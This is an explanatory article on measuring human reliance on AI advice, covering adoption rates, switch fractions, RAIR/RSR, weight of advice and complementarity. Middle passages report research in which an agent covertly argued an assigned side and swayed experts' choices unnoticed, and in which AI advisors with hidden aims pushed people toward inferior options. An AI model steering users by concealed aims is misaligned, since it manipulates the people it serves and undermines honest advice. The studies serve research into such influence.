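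One alternative is to add up the change and the room for change separately across all cases before dividing, as the worked example does. No case then needs a special rule, but cases with more room for change have more influence on the result.

Researchers also need to know what the AI recommended, which can be unclear when it answers in words. In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people judged whether news headlines were accurate with ChatGPT's help, but its answers were unsure for 65% of the true headlines. Berger and colleagues counted these answers as incorrect, as DeVerna and colleagues had. A reader who saw an unsure answer and judged a true headline to be false would therefore seem to have followed ChatGPT's advice, even though it had not classified the headline as false.

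Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with a correct prediction adopted it only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues found this reluctance in every dataset, including the four where nobody gave an initial answer. This suggests that commitment to an initial answer isn't the only reason people reject advice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because the tasks differed and scoring cases with no room for change as zero may have lowered the rates in those four datasets.

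Comparison with a control group can show how much the AI changed people's decisions overall, but not which people followed the AI. It also requires extra participants, some of whom have to work without the tool. In a hospital that already considers the tool helpful, doctors may object to withholding it from some patients.

### Randomising what the AI recommends

Researchers can also give everyone a recommendation, choosing between options A and B by coin flip. People who ignore the recommendation will match it half the time on average, however popular each option is. Suppose 80% of people would choose A without the AI. If they all ignore it, 80% match when it recommends A and 20% match when it recommends B, which averages to 50%. A match rate reliably above 50% is therefore evidence that the AI influenced people.

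Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, applied this method to work with an AI agent, a system that can carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running the code for an analysis. Anthropic, which makes the agent, says in its summary of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The study tested that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect something has had.

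Each participant spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms and then recommend expanding or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions they made, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

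A separate coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know that the agent had been told which side to take.

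On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Some would have chosen that side anyway, so the agent determined fewer than 86% of the decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately chose against the agent, its position determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever side the agent took, and the coin put the agent on their side about half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

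Initial answers would have been hard to collect in this study. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and KIberblick reports that many participants probably had no opinion at that point. Asking them to choose first would have made them form a view they might never have formed otherwise. Randomisation can detect the agent's influence whether or not people start with a view. When participants had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, they switched 60% of the time.

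Their explanations gave little sign of this influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The others weren't necessarily hiding its role, since people justifying a choice naturally give their reasons rather than say where the reasons came from. But a researcher who relied on these explanations would have missed most of the agent's influence. Experts can also be unaware of influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The altered prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but the estate agents largely denied it.

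This design doesn't require a correct answer, because researchers compare the choices people make under the two results of the coin flip. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual approach to over-reliance assumes a correct answer exists. Many expert decisions don't have one, but randomisation still lets researchers measure the AI's influence on them.

The design cannot show whether participants were wrong to defer to the agent, because both options were defensible. Herdagdelen and colleagues did check whether participants recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's effect. The agent's position raised the rate of such recommendations by an estimated 23 percentage points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

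To find out whether influence does harm, researchers have to include a better and a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options in a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI advisor. The researchers designed one option to be the best and gave some advisors a hidden aim of promoting an inferior one. In the financial decisions, those advisors raised preference for the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Because the researchers knew which option was best, they could conclude that the advice had made people's preferences worse.

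Researchers who randomise an AI's recommendations must also choose which ones to randomise. In the farming study, the agent's position on the final decision, whether to expand or end the programme, had an estimated effect of only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But its positions on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can shape a conclusion through the choices that lead to it. A researcher who randomised only the last piece of advice might have concluded that the agent had little influence.

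The study was also limited to one task with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect of 72 points is too large for late registration to be a likely explanation.

Randomisation is also unsuitable for many real decisions. If one treatment is clearly better for a patient, a coin flip would make the AI recommend the worse one half the time. This could harm patients, and doctors might notice the bad advice and stop following it. Their behaviour would then no longer show how they respond to a good system.

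Unlike most agents, the one in the farming study was told to argue for one side. People might defer less to an agent that set out both options. But even when the researchers assigned it no side, the study's agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, most analysts would therefore get the same advice, and researchers would have no group that got the opposite advice to compare them with.

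## Computing the measures

A record of initial answers, predictions and final decisions can yield about a dozen different rates. Many count the same decisions and differ only in what the researcher divides by. In the worked example, the person switches to the AI's answer 22 times, which one study could report as 22% and another as 58%.

### Agreement and switching

Two common measures require only a record of what the person and the AI chose, not the correct answers:

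agreement fraction = final decisions that match the prediction ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

In the worked example, the agreement fraction is 84/100, or 84%, and the switch fraction is 22/38, or 58%. Dividing the 22 switches by all 100 decisions gives 22%.

Researchers have reported all three figures as adoption or reliance. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and used the agreement and switch fractions as their two measures of reliance. Wang and colleagues calculated an adjusted adoption rate in the overprescribing experiment by dividing the number of changes towards the AI's advice by the total number of decisions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) define an "adoption rate" as the percentage of tasks in which a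 participant switched to the AI's decision.

Li and colleagues' adoption rate is probably a switch fraction, although that wording suggests they divided by all tasks. Their participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People working without help were right about 65% of the time, so the average participant and the AI must have agreed on the right city in at least 35% of tasks. The participant could therefore have switched in at most 65% of tasks. The adoption rate in one group was almost 70%, which is too high to be a share of all tasks. Anyone who reads it that way will greatly overestimate how many answers the AI changed.

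The agreement and switch fractions are related. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, then:

agreement fraction = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch fraction

For the worked example, this gives 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.58 = 0.84. The agreement fraction can therefore rise because people switch more often or because they agreed with the AI more often before seeing its advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, varied the number of AI advisors and found that the two fractions diverged. In their first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Each model was right on 35 of the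 50 cases, but the models made different mistakes. When the models disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba counted a match with the majority as agreement.

These were the averages for predictions about reoffending:

| Number of advisors | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 40% |
| 5 | 85% | 40% |

Agreement and switching were both higher with five advisors than with one, but only the rise in agreement was statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that people had not come to rely on the AI more, because the agreement fraction measures only whether the final answer matched the majority.

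The formula implies that people initially agreed with the advice in about 70% of cases with one advisor and 75% with five. If initial agreement had stayed at 70%, the increase in switching would have raised the agreement fraction only to 82%. By this rough estimate, about 3 of the 5 percentage points of extra agreement came from higher initial agreement. Initial agreement may have been higher because a majority of five models makes fewer odd predictions than a single model.

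However, switching may still have changed. The reported averages and spread are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 21. The switch fraction was less precise than the agreement fraction, partly because it used only each person's 12 to 15 disagreements rather than all 50 decisions.

### Scoring decisions against the correct answer

Neither fraction depends on whether the AI was right. If researchers know the correct answers, they can separate the disagreements in which only the AI was right from those in which only the person was. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure for each:

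relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a correct prediction ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept against a wrong prediction ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In the worked example, RAIR is 15/24, or 62.5%, and RSR is 7/14, or 50%.

Researchers need to report both RAIR and RSR, because someone who accepts every prediction has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores every prediction has the reverse. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people predicted incomes with the help of three advisors. When the advisors were unanimous, RAIR was 90% and RSR was 21%. When they were split, RAIR was 46% and RSR was 60%. People were more likely to follow the advisors when they were unanimous, whether or not their answer was right.

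He and colleagues also report a single score that covers both kinds of disagreement, "accuracy with initial disagreement", which is the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct decision. In the worked example, the person corrects a mistake in 15 and keeps a right answer in 7, so the score is 22/38, or 58%. The switch fraction has the same value here only because the number of harmful switches also happens to be 7.

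All these scores require an initial answer. In a concurrent design, researchers can still sort final decisions by whether the prediction was right:

acceptance of wrong predictions = wrong predictions accepted ÷ all wrong predictions

rejection of correct predictions = correct predictions rejected ÷ all correct predictions

In the worked example, the AI makes 20 wrong predictions and the person's final answer matches 13 of them, so the acceptance rate for wrong predictions is 65%. In six of those 13 cases, the person had already reached the same wrong answer alone. The AI also makes 80 correct predictions, of which the person rejects 9, or 11%. This rate is low partly because the person had already given the right answer in 56 of the 80 cases.

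The choice of denominator can change which error looks more serious. Raees and Papangelis give formulas that divide both errors by the number of initial disagreements. All three calculations here use the same 100 decisions:

| What the researcher divides by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong or all correct predictions | 13/20 = 65% | 9/80 = 11% |
| All initial disagreements | 7/38 = 18% | 9/38 = 24% |
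| Disagreements where only the person, or only the AI, was right | 7/14 = 50% | 9/24 = 37.5% |

Dividing by all disagreements makes under-reliance look like the larger problem, whereas the other two calculations make over-reliance look larger. It also mixes how willing the person was to make each kind of error with how many chances they had to make it. The person had 24 chances to keep a wrong answer over a correct prediction, but only 14 chances to abandon a right answer for an incorrect prediction.

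Rates that include cases where the person already agreed with the AI also vary with skill, as they may have done in the overprescribing experiment. An example is Li and colleagues' "disuse rate", the percentage of tasks in which a participant did not switch to the AI's correct prediction. The rate was 73% among participants whose AI gave confidence scores that matched its accuracy on average. People usually got about two-thirds of the photographs right without help, so these participants cannot have kept wrong answers against 73% of correct predictions. The rate must also include cases where they already agreed with the AI.

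In the worked example, the person switches to 15 of the 80 correct predictions, so a disuse rate calculated this way would be 65/80, or 81%. A more skilled person might start with the right answer in 64 of the 80 cases and switch in 10 of the other 16, the same 62.5% as the first person. Their disuse rate would be 70/80, or 87.5%. A reader might wrongly conclude that both people wasted most of the AI's good advice, and that the more skilled person wasted more.

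### Three ways to label the same decision

The initial answer, the prediction and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes for labelling them.

The "traditional" scheme uses only the prediction and the final decision. The "appropriateness" scheme, from Schemmer and colleagues, also uses the person's initial answer, and labels only the cases where either that answer or the AI's prediction was right, but not both. The "dominance" scheme, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, describes how far the AI dominates the person's judgment and whether the result is good or bad.

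| Initial answer | Prediction | Final decision | Cases in the worked example | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
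| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

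Under the traditional scheme, every correct final decision counts as "appropriate reliance", so the share of appropriate reliance equals the person's final accuracy, which is 78% in the worked example. These correct decisions include the 7 where the person was right to ignore the AI and the 56 where they didn't need it.

The dominance scheme defines "over-reliance" differently, as any case where the person gives up their own answer for the AI's, even if doing so corrects a mistake. The worked example therefore contains 13 cases of over-reliance under the traditional scheme and 22 under the dominance scheme, of which 15 are beneficial. The appropriateness scheme has no category with that name, but its nearest equivalent, "incorrect AI reliance", contains 7 cases.

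Two of the combinations never occur in the worked example because they require the person to abandon an answer that the AI shares. This can happen when the AI explains its answer badly. For example, a person and an AI might both judge a hotel review to be genuine, but the AI might give such a weak reason that the person changes their mind.

The labels work best when there are only two possible answers. The questions in He and colleagues' study had four options each, so a participant could choose A and the AI could recommend B when the correct answer was C. If the participant then switched to B, the switch fraction would include the case, but RAIR and RSR would leave it out because neither the participant's first answer nor the AI's recommendation was correct. The table above would put this participant in the same row as someone who chose B from the start. Researchers who offer more than two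 options should report these switches separately.

### How often studies use each measure

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in the 22 studies they reviewed:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |
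| Weight of advice | 1 |

The count for the switch fraction is uncertain because Raees and Papangelis mention eight studies but list seven. The counts also understate how often researchers in general use agreement and switching, because they excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. They wanted studies that tried to assess whether reliance was appropriate.

Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, so some used both. Ten studies followed the traditional scheme, ten the appropriateness scheme and two the dominance scheme. The appropriateness scheme dates only from 2023, so it spread quickly.

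More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance. This is a problem because making people ignore the AI easily reduces over-reliance, and a study that reported only over-reliance would make this look like an improvement. If the person in the worked example never switched, their acceptance of wrong predictions would fall from 65% to 30%. But their rejection of correct predictions would rise from 11% to 30%, and their accuracy would fall from 78% to 70%.

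### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the measure that Yaniv applied to guesses about historical dates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who moves from 100 to 120 after receiving advice of 140 has covered 20 of the 40 units between their estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Someone who moves from 100 to 110 after receiving advice of 102 has moved 10 units across a gap of 2, so the weight is 5. The second person moved half as far but scores ten times as high because the gap was so small. They may have just remembered a relevant fact or rounded their answer.

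The weight can also be negative. Someone who moves from 100 to 95 after receiving advice of 140 has a weight of −0.125. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

A single extreme score can distort an average. If nine people have a weight of 0.3 and one has a weight of 5, the mean is 0.77. Nine of the ten moved less than a third of the way to the advice, but the mean makes it look as if people typically moved about three-quarters of the way.

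Researchers often respond by truncating the scores, raising negative weights to 0 and lowering weights above 1 to 1. In the example of ten people, truncation reduces the mean to 0.37. But it records someone who went well past the advice as having adopted it exactly. It can also make useless advice look influential, as Berger and colleagues' rule of replacing negative acceptance rates with zero can.

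Another option is to exclude cases where the advice was close to the person's initial estimate. This removes the most unstable scores, but the excluded cases often involve easy questions or skilled participants. The remaining average describes how people respond when they and the AI are further apart. Researchers should choose their rules before seeing the data, then check whether other reasonable rules would change the result.

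*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports such a check. In an online game, 69 people acted as city managers and made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. After each initial forecast, they could receive a recommendation and revise their answer. The game attributed recommendations to an "enterprise AI" belonging to the city, a "personal AI" from outside it, or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

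Liu and Sinchaisri excluded rounds where the gap was less than 5 units, truncated the remaining weights, and averaged them within each participant and then across participants. They then tried other minimum gaps, from any gap above zero to 10 units, with and without truncation. None of these changes moved any source's average by more than 0.03.

The method of combining the rounds mattered much more. Liu and Sinchaisri also estimated a pooled weight for each source, which is the single weight that best fits all the participants' revisions at once. These are the results for rounds with only one source of advice:

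| Source of advice | Mean weight of advice | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The pooled weight is higher because the method minimises squared errors, so each round counts in proportion to the square of its gap. Suppose a participant ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away. The weights are 0 and 0.8, so the mean is 0.4. The pooled weight is 0.79, because the larger gap counts 100 times as much. Liu and Sinchaisri's pooled weights therefore suggest that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast.

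Enterprise AI ranks lowest by mean weight but highest by pooled weight. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences between the mean weights aren't statistically significant and the uncertainty ranges for the pooled weights overlap widely. Each source also came with its own forecasting tasks, so a difference might reflect the tasks rather than the sources. Still, a researcher who calculated only one of the two figures might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which advisor people preferred.

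The mean better describes how a typical participant responds, while the pooled weight is more useful for predicting final forecasts when large disagreements matter most. Researchers should say which one they used, since the same people's responses to the same personal AI can give a weight of 0.55 by one measure and 0.41 by the other.

The basic formula doesn't work when people receive two recommendations at once, because a single movement could be a response to either. In rounds with both AIs, Liu and Sinchaisri instead fitted the final forecast as a mixture of three numbers:

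final forecast = 0.35 × initial forecast + 0.37 × enterprise AI's advice + 0.28 × personal AI's advice

For example, someone who first forecasts 100, then sees 200 from the enterprise AI and 300 from the personal AI, would be expected to settle on 193. To estimate these weights, researchers need rounds in which the two recommendations differ from the initial forecast by different amounts. If the recommendations were always the same, they couldn't tell which one had influenced the participant.

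An average can also hide very different kinds of behaviour. A mean weight of 0.41 could come from a group in which everyone moves 41% of the way to the advice, or from one in which 41% of people adopt the advice completely and 59% ignore it. In the second group, a designer might want to find out why most people ignore the advice.

Another part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment shows a similar mix, but in whether people looked at the advice rather than how much weight they gave it. In two rounds, participants had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it 51% of the time. If each of the 69 participants had had a 51% chance of seeing it in each round, about 17 would have seen it in neither round, 34 in one and 18 in both. The actual numbers were 28, 12 and 29. Most people saw the advice both times or never, so the average of about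 one round in two described only 12 participants.

Researchers can reveal such a mix in weights of advice by reporting the share at or near 0, the share at or near 1, and the share in between.

### Small denominators

RAIR and RSR each use only a small part of the data. If a participant makes 20 decisions with the same proportions as in the worked example, about five count towards RAIR and about three towards RSR.

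With three cases, RSR can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A participant who keeps their own answer in half of such cases in the long run has a one in four chance of scoring either 0% or 100%. About one participant in 20 will have no cases, and therefore no RSR. Even 100 decisions don't give a precise result for one person. The worked example's RSR of 7/14 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 27% to 73%.

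Some published experiments have even fewer cases per participant. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people answered two batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. Each participant's RSR for a batch therefore came from at most two cases, and anyone whose initial answers to those two questions were both wrong had no score.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant judged eight reviews with a bonus for correct answers, eight with an added penalty for wrong ones, and eight with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews, and people's first answers were right only about 52% of the time. On average, each participant therefore had about two cases for RAIR and two for RSR in each condition.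 With two cases, changing one decision moves the score by 50 percentage points.

Haduong and Smith had about 100 participants for each type of explanation they tested, so their averages are more stable than the individual scores. But the individual scores are so noisy that it is hard to tell whether a participant's reliance is related to their personality, skill or trust in the AI.

The simplest remedy is to collect more decisions. With the proportions in the worked example, a participant would need to make about 70 decisions to produce ten cases for RSR. Researchers can also make the AI wrong more often, as Haduong and Smith did, but participants may then notice its mistakes and follow it less than they would a more accurate system.

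Researchers can also add up the cases from all participants before dividing. Suppose one participant keeps a right answer in their only case and another does so in 2 of 8. The average of their RSR scores is 62.5%, but the pooled RSR is 3/9, or 33%. Pooling prevents the first participant's single case from counting as much as the second's eight, but it gives more influence to participants with more cases. These are usually people whose initial answers were often right, for RSR, or often wrong, for RAIR.

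A statistical model that predicts each decision separately, and lets participants differ in their general willingness to switch, uses the data better than either kind of average. Whichever method researchers choose, they should publish the number of cases in each of the eight combinations of initial answer, prediction and final decision. For yes-or-no decisions, readers can then calculate any of the overall rates and see whether an RSR of 50% came from 700 of 1,400 cases or one of two.

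## Judging whether people followed the AI when they should have

In the worked example, the person's final answers match 84 of the AI's 100 predictions, and 78 of the 100 answers are correct. Someone else could also match 84 predictions and get anywhere from 64 to 96 answers right. Researchers therefore need to know which predictions people accepted, as well as how many, to judge reliance. They also need a standard for which ones people should have accepted, and they disagree about the standard.

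### From adoption to accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive this range with simple accounting. When a decision has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong prediction always gives a right answer, and overriding a correct prediction always gives a wrong one. In all other cases the final answer is the AI's, so:

final accuracy = AI accuracy − wrong overrides + correct overrides

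A wrong override here means rejecting a correct prediction, and both right and wrong overrides are counted as shares of all decisions. In the worked example, the person rejects 9 correct predictions and 7 wrong ones, so their accuracy is 80 − 9 + 7 = 78%.

A person who adopts 84 of an AI's 100 predictions overrides 16, but the adoption rate doesn't show how many of those overrides are correct. If the person overrode only wrong predictions, they would correct 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes and reach 96% accuracy. If they overrode only correct predictions, they would add 16 mistakes and fall to 64%.

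The adoption rate still matters because it limits how accurate a person's decisions can be. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person can get every decision right only by accepting exactly 80% of its predictions. Someone who accepts fewer than 60% will be less accurate than the AI. They override more than 40 predictions in every 100, but at most 20 of those are wrong, so they replace more than 20 correct predictions with wrong answers.

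The adoption rate also affects the accuracy of people who cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Such people override the same share of each, so Schoeffer and colleagues calculate their expected accuracy as:

adoption rate × AI accuracy + (1 − adoption rate) × (1 − AI accuracy)

With an adoption rate of 84% and an AI accuracy of 80%, someone with no ability to choose which predictions to override would be 70.4% accurate. The person in the worked example is 78% accurate, so they have some of that ability. But someone without it would also become more accurate by overriding less. Each increase of 10 percentage points in adoption would add 6 points to their accuracy, until they accepted everything and reached the AI's 80%. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

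Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given adoption rate to 1 for the highest. The person in the worked example scores (78 − 64) ÷ (96 − 64), or 0.44. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend the score for comparing studies that used different AI systems, but the score for random overriding depends on the AI's accuracy. At an adoption rate of 84%, someone who overrides at random would score 0.2 with an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.4 with one that is right 60% of the time. Researchers who compare scores between studies should report the score for random overriding in each.

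Comparing people's accuracy with the accuracy expected from random overriding can show how well they choose which predictions to override. In one of three earlier experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, participants saw either static or interactive explanations from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. They accepted 86% to 88% of its predictions and got about 61% of their decisions right. If they had overridden the same number of predictions at random, they would have got about 63% right.

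### When people and AI do better together

With the AI's help, the person in the worked example does better than their own 70% but not better than the AI's 80%. They benefit from the AI but don't achieve complementarity, which would require the two together to do better than either alone.

When decisions are yes-or-no and nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, complementarity has two conditions. Switches that correct a mistake must outnumber switches that introduce one, or the person with the AI won't beat the person alone. Correct overrides must also outnumber wrong ones, or the person with the AI won't beat the AI alone. The worked example meets the first condition, with 15 against 7, but not the second, with 7 against 9. If the person had kept three more of the right answers they gave up, they would have reached 81% and achieved complementarity.

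In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse these conditions formally and conclude that complementarity depends on how well the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes. High accuracy on both sides is not enough, because they cannot help each other if they fail on the same cases. In the seven clinical case studies they analysed, complementarity could survive even when doctors accepted some of the AI's advice uncritically, as long as the doctors and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

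Most experiments do not test for complementarity, because they never measure how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments in which people worked with generative AI. The agents extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of those comparisons included how the AI performed alone.

| Comparison | 2026 analysis | 2024 analysis by the same researchers |
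|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.53 | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.23 |

The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and shared almost no studies with the new one. Both show the same pattern, which is good evidence that people often benefit from AI without adding anything to what it could do alone. The size of the shortfall is less certain because the experiments varied widely and measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and because Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

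The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended on who was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One possible reason is that a very accurate AI makes few mistakes for a person to correct and many correct predictions for them to override by accident. Campagner and colleagues also found that the doctors in their clinical cases corrected the AI less when it was much stronger than the doctors, a problem they call the dominance trap.

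### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A person may do worse than the AI because they followed it too rarely, too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees both the person's initial answer and the AI's prediction and chooses between them. The steps of this comparison are easiest to follow in the worked example, with a payment of one dollar for each correct answer.

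The reliance level is the same as the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. In the worked example, it is 22/38, or 58%.

The rational baseline is the most the ideal decision-maker could earn if they had to either always use the person's answer or always use the AI's. The first would earn $70 and the second $80, so the baseline is $80. A person who earns more than this has achieved complementarity.

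The rational benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the AI's answer and the person's in each case. We assume for now that the ideal decision-maker always knows which answer is right. They follow the AI in the 24 cases where only it is right and the person in the 14 where only the person is right. Together with the 56 cases where both are right, this earns $94. The remaining 6 cases earn nothing because both answers are wrong. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so the ideal reliance level is 63%.

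The benchmark is $14 higher than the baseline, and this difference is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of always using the better one. Guo and colleagues measure losses in units of this amount.

Guo and colleagues' mis-reliant rational benchmark is how much the ideal decision-maker could earn if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The ideal decision-maker would rank the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer was likely to be than the person's, then follow the AI in the top 22. All 22 would come from the 24 cases where only the AI was right, so the ideal decision-maker would miss two correct answers and earn $92.

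The person actually earned $78, which is $16 less than the rational benchmark. The $92 figure divides that shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (94 − 92) ÷ 14 = 0.14

discrimination loss = (92 − 78) ÷ 14 = 1.0

Reliance loss is the part of the shortfall that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, nearly all of the shortfall is discrimination loss, so helping the person recognise when the AI is wrong would be much more useful than persuading them to follow it slightly more often.

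Guo and colleagues express both losses as payoffs partly because the distance from the ideal reliance level can be misleading. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would yield the same payoff, however far it was from the ideal.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance by level

Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as a reliance level above the ideal and under-reliance as one below it. By this definition, the person in the worked example under-relies, because their level is 58% and the ideal is 63%. But researchers who judge each case separately would count 13 of the person's 22 mistakes as over-reliance, because in those cases the person accepted a wrong prediction.

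Guo and colleagues developed their framework partly because they saw this contradiction in published studies. People did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that they had followed it too little, but most of their mistakes came from accepting its wrong predictions. In the worked example, the contradiction arises because the person and the AI had both been wrong from the start in 6 of those 13 mistakes, so choosing between their answers could not have helped. Where the two had disagreed, the person rejected 9 correct predictions and accepted 7 wrong ones, so they followed the AI two fewer times than they should have.

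Schoeffer and colleagues describe people as over-relying when they adopt the AI's predictions more often than the AI is right. The person in the worked example accepts 84% of predictions from an AI that is right 80% of the time, so they over-rely by this definition but under-rely by Guo and colleagues'. A study that reports over-reliance without defining it could be using either definition or counting individual mistakes.

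A reliance level can also look ideal when the decisions are poor, because accepting wrong predictions offsets rejecting correct ones. If the person had accepted 9 wrong predictions instead of 7, they would have followed the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements, the ideal level, but their accuracy would have fallen two percentage points, to 76%.

Discrimination loss has a similar weakness. Someone who accepts every prediction earns $80, the same as an ideal decision-maker who had to accept every prediction. The person's discrimination loss is therefore zero, even though they did not try to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Their whole shortfall counts as reliance loss. A low discrimination loss is evidence of good judgment only when the person accepted some predictions, rejected others, and could have chosen badly.

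### What the ideal decision-maker can know

The $94 benchmark is an upper bound because it assumes that the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues' calculations also produce an upper bound when every case is unique, as with hotel reviews. Their ideal decision-maker learns from the experiment's own data which source was right for each kind of case, so if each kind contains only one review, the decision-maker learns the answer to that review.

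Guo and colleagues calculate a lower bound by using an algorithm to group similar cases, then finding the best source to follow in each group. Grouping discards some information that a perfect decision-maker could have used, so the result tends to understate what is possible. In a group of two or three cases, the best source may be best only by luck, so they choose the groups using part of the data and check that the results hold on the rest.

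These assumptions can change the ideal reliance level a lot. Suppose the 38 disagreements in the worked example fall into two recognisable groups. In the 20 short cases, the AI is right 18 times and the person twice. In the 18 long cases, the AI is right 6 times and the person 12. A decision-maker who knows only these proportions should follow the AI in every short case and the person in every long one.

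| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Ideal reliance level | Correct decisions | How the person's 58% compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each source is right overall | 100% | 80 | Under-reliance |
| How often each is right in short and long cases | 53% | 86 | Over-reliance |
| Who is right in every case | 63% | 94 | Under-reliance |

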